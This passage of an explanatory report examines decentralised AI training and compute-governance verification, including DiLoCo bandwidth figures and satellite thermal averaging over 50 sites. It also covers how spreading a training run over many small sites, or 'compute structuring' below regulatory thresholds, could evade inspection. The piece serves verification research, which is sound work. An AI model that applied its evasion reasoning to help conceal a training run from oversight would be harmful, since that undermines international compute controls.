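16 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

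Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, needed about 235,000 updates. With a 27-minute exchange after every update, the exchanges alone would take 12 years.

A method called DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, avoids most of this delay. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before combining its changes with those of the other sites. The run would need 470 exchanges, which would take about nine days in total. Compressing each change from 16 bits to 4 would reduce that to just over two days.

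The copies drift apart between exchanges, so some of the work is wasted, and the waste grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5, according to Epoch AI, whose naive extrapolation gives a factor of 6 for 10,000 sites. Both figures fit a rule in which the loss grows by a factor of 1.5 each time the number of sites grows eightfold. Applied to the 500 MW network, the rule gives:

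| Sites | Computation needed for an equally good model | Single site that would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 times as much | 365 MW |
| 50 | 2.1 times as much | 233 MW |
| 500 | 3.4 times as much | 149 MW |

The last two rows go far beyond the eight sites that researchers tested, so they are only a rough guide. If they are right, a developer who spread the work over 500 sites would be nearly invisible but lose about 70% of the computing power, and a government with plenty of chips might accept that loss.

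Newer results suggest that the loss could be smaller. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for conventional training. Models trained with the method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained models.

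Nearly equal scores do not necessarily mean that little computation was wasted, because scores can rise slowly as computation increases. A 12-billion-parameter model is also small. But the method also helps a dispersed developer because sites do not have to wait for one another. In tests, training continued after whole groups of chips failed. Large conventional runs are more fragile. Lee and colleagues report that Meta's chips averaged about 47,000 chip-hours between interruptions, which means one every 28 minutes for a job on 100,000 chips. The new method can also mix older and newer chips, so a developer could use whatever hardware each site had.

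Reinforcement learning is even easier to divide. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Sites can generate these attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they need to communicate less. To train its INTELLECT-2 model, the company Prime Intellect combined attempts over the internet from more than 800 machines or groups of machines.

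### Why volunteer networks lag behind

Networks of volunteers and small companies have trained models over the internet for several years. At the end of 2025, their largest runs had used about a thousandth of the computation behind the leading developers' largest models. The computation used in the networks' largest runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the leading developers. If both rates continued through 2026, the gap would now be about 250-fold.

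The largest active network that Epoch AI found could perform 9 × 10^17 useful operations a second, or about 8 × 10^24 in 100 days. That is below 10^25 but above 10^24, the lowest of the proposed limits, so even a network this size could matter under a strict agreement.

The gap is weak evidence of what a government could do. Epoch AI concludes that internet connections are unlikely to hold volunteer networks back for long, and that the networks' main difficulty is gathering enough chips. A government that already owned 296,000 chips would not have that difficulty. It could also use dedicated fibre between some of its sites and would not have to coordinate strangers' computers that join and leave at will.

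### What dispersal leaves for other methods

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that this trend makes training harder to detect and shut down, and raises the risk of "compute structuring", dividing the work so that each part stays below a regulatory threshold. A rule that applied only to sites above 100 MW would encourage this. Baker and colleagues avoid this loophole by defining a large-scale cluster as thousands of advanced chips under one controller, even if the chips are in many locations.

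They also judge that as decentralized development becomes more successful, inspections for hidden clusters become less effective, including inspections that start from satellite images. They expect whistleblower programs and chain-of-custody checks, which follow chips from factory to destination, to remain effective when the clusters are small. Fifty sites need more technicians, electricians and suppliers than one, so more people could reveal the scheme. This advantage would shrink if each site's staff believed they were running an ordinary data center.

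Spreading the work may also weaken the electrical evidence that several sites are working on one job. With DiLoCo, the sites could run hundreds of training steps without waiting for one another, so rapid swings in power use at one site need not match those at another.

### When another source names the sites

Suppose a whistleblower gives the December inspector the addresses of all 50 sites. The routine archives will cover each one from March to May, but sharp thermal images are much less likely to exist.

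At a single 10 MW site, the Landsat images would prove little. With five usable images from before the run and five from during it, the measured change in temperature is uncertain by about 0.6°C, and the cooling yard would add at most 0.45°C. But random errors shrink when the analyst averages the change over all 50 sites:

0.63°C ÷ √50 ≈ 0.09°C

The expected rise is now five times the uncertainty. For 500 sites of 1 MW each, the uncertainty falls to about 0.03°C, but the expected rise is only 0.045°C, so the result would remain doubtful.

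Averaging would not remove an error that all the sites share, such as spring sunshine warming their roofs more than those of the comparison buildings. Wrong addresses on the list and cooling yards that straddle several pixels would weaken the signal. A positive result would support the claim that the sites as a group became active in March, but would not show which of them did.

A dispersed run also appears in many more images than a concentrated one. Landsat would pass over the 50 sites about 550 times in 90 days and, with average cloud, take about 275 usable images, or three a day. That would make a long pause across the whole network harder to hide. A pause at a few sites would reveal less about the run as a whole, because the newer training methods can continue without those sites.

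Optical images could also show similar equipment appearing at many sites at about the same time. If 40 of the 50 buildings each gained the same set of five chillers within a few months, that would probably not be a coincidence, even if the chillers at any one building looked ordinary. The inspector could then ask for the electricity bills. A 10 MW load running from March to May uses about 22,000 megawatt-hours, far more than an ordinary warehouse would need.
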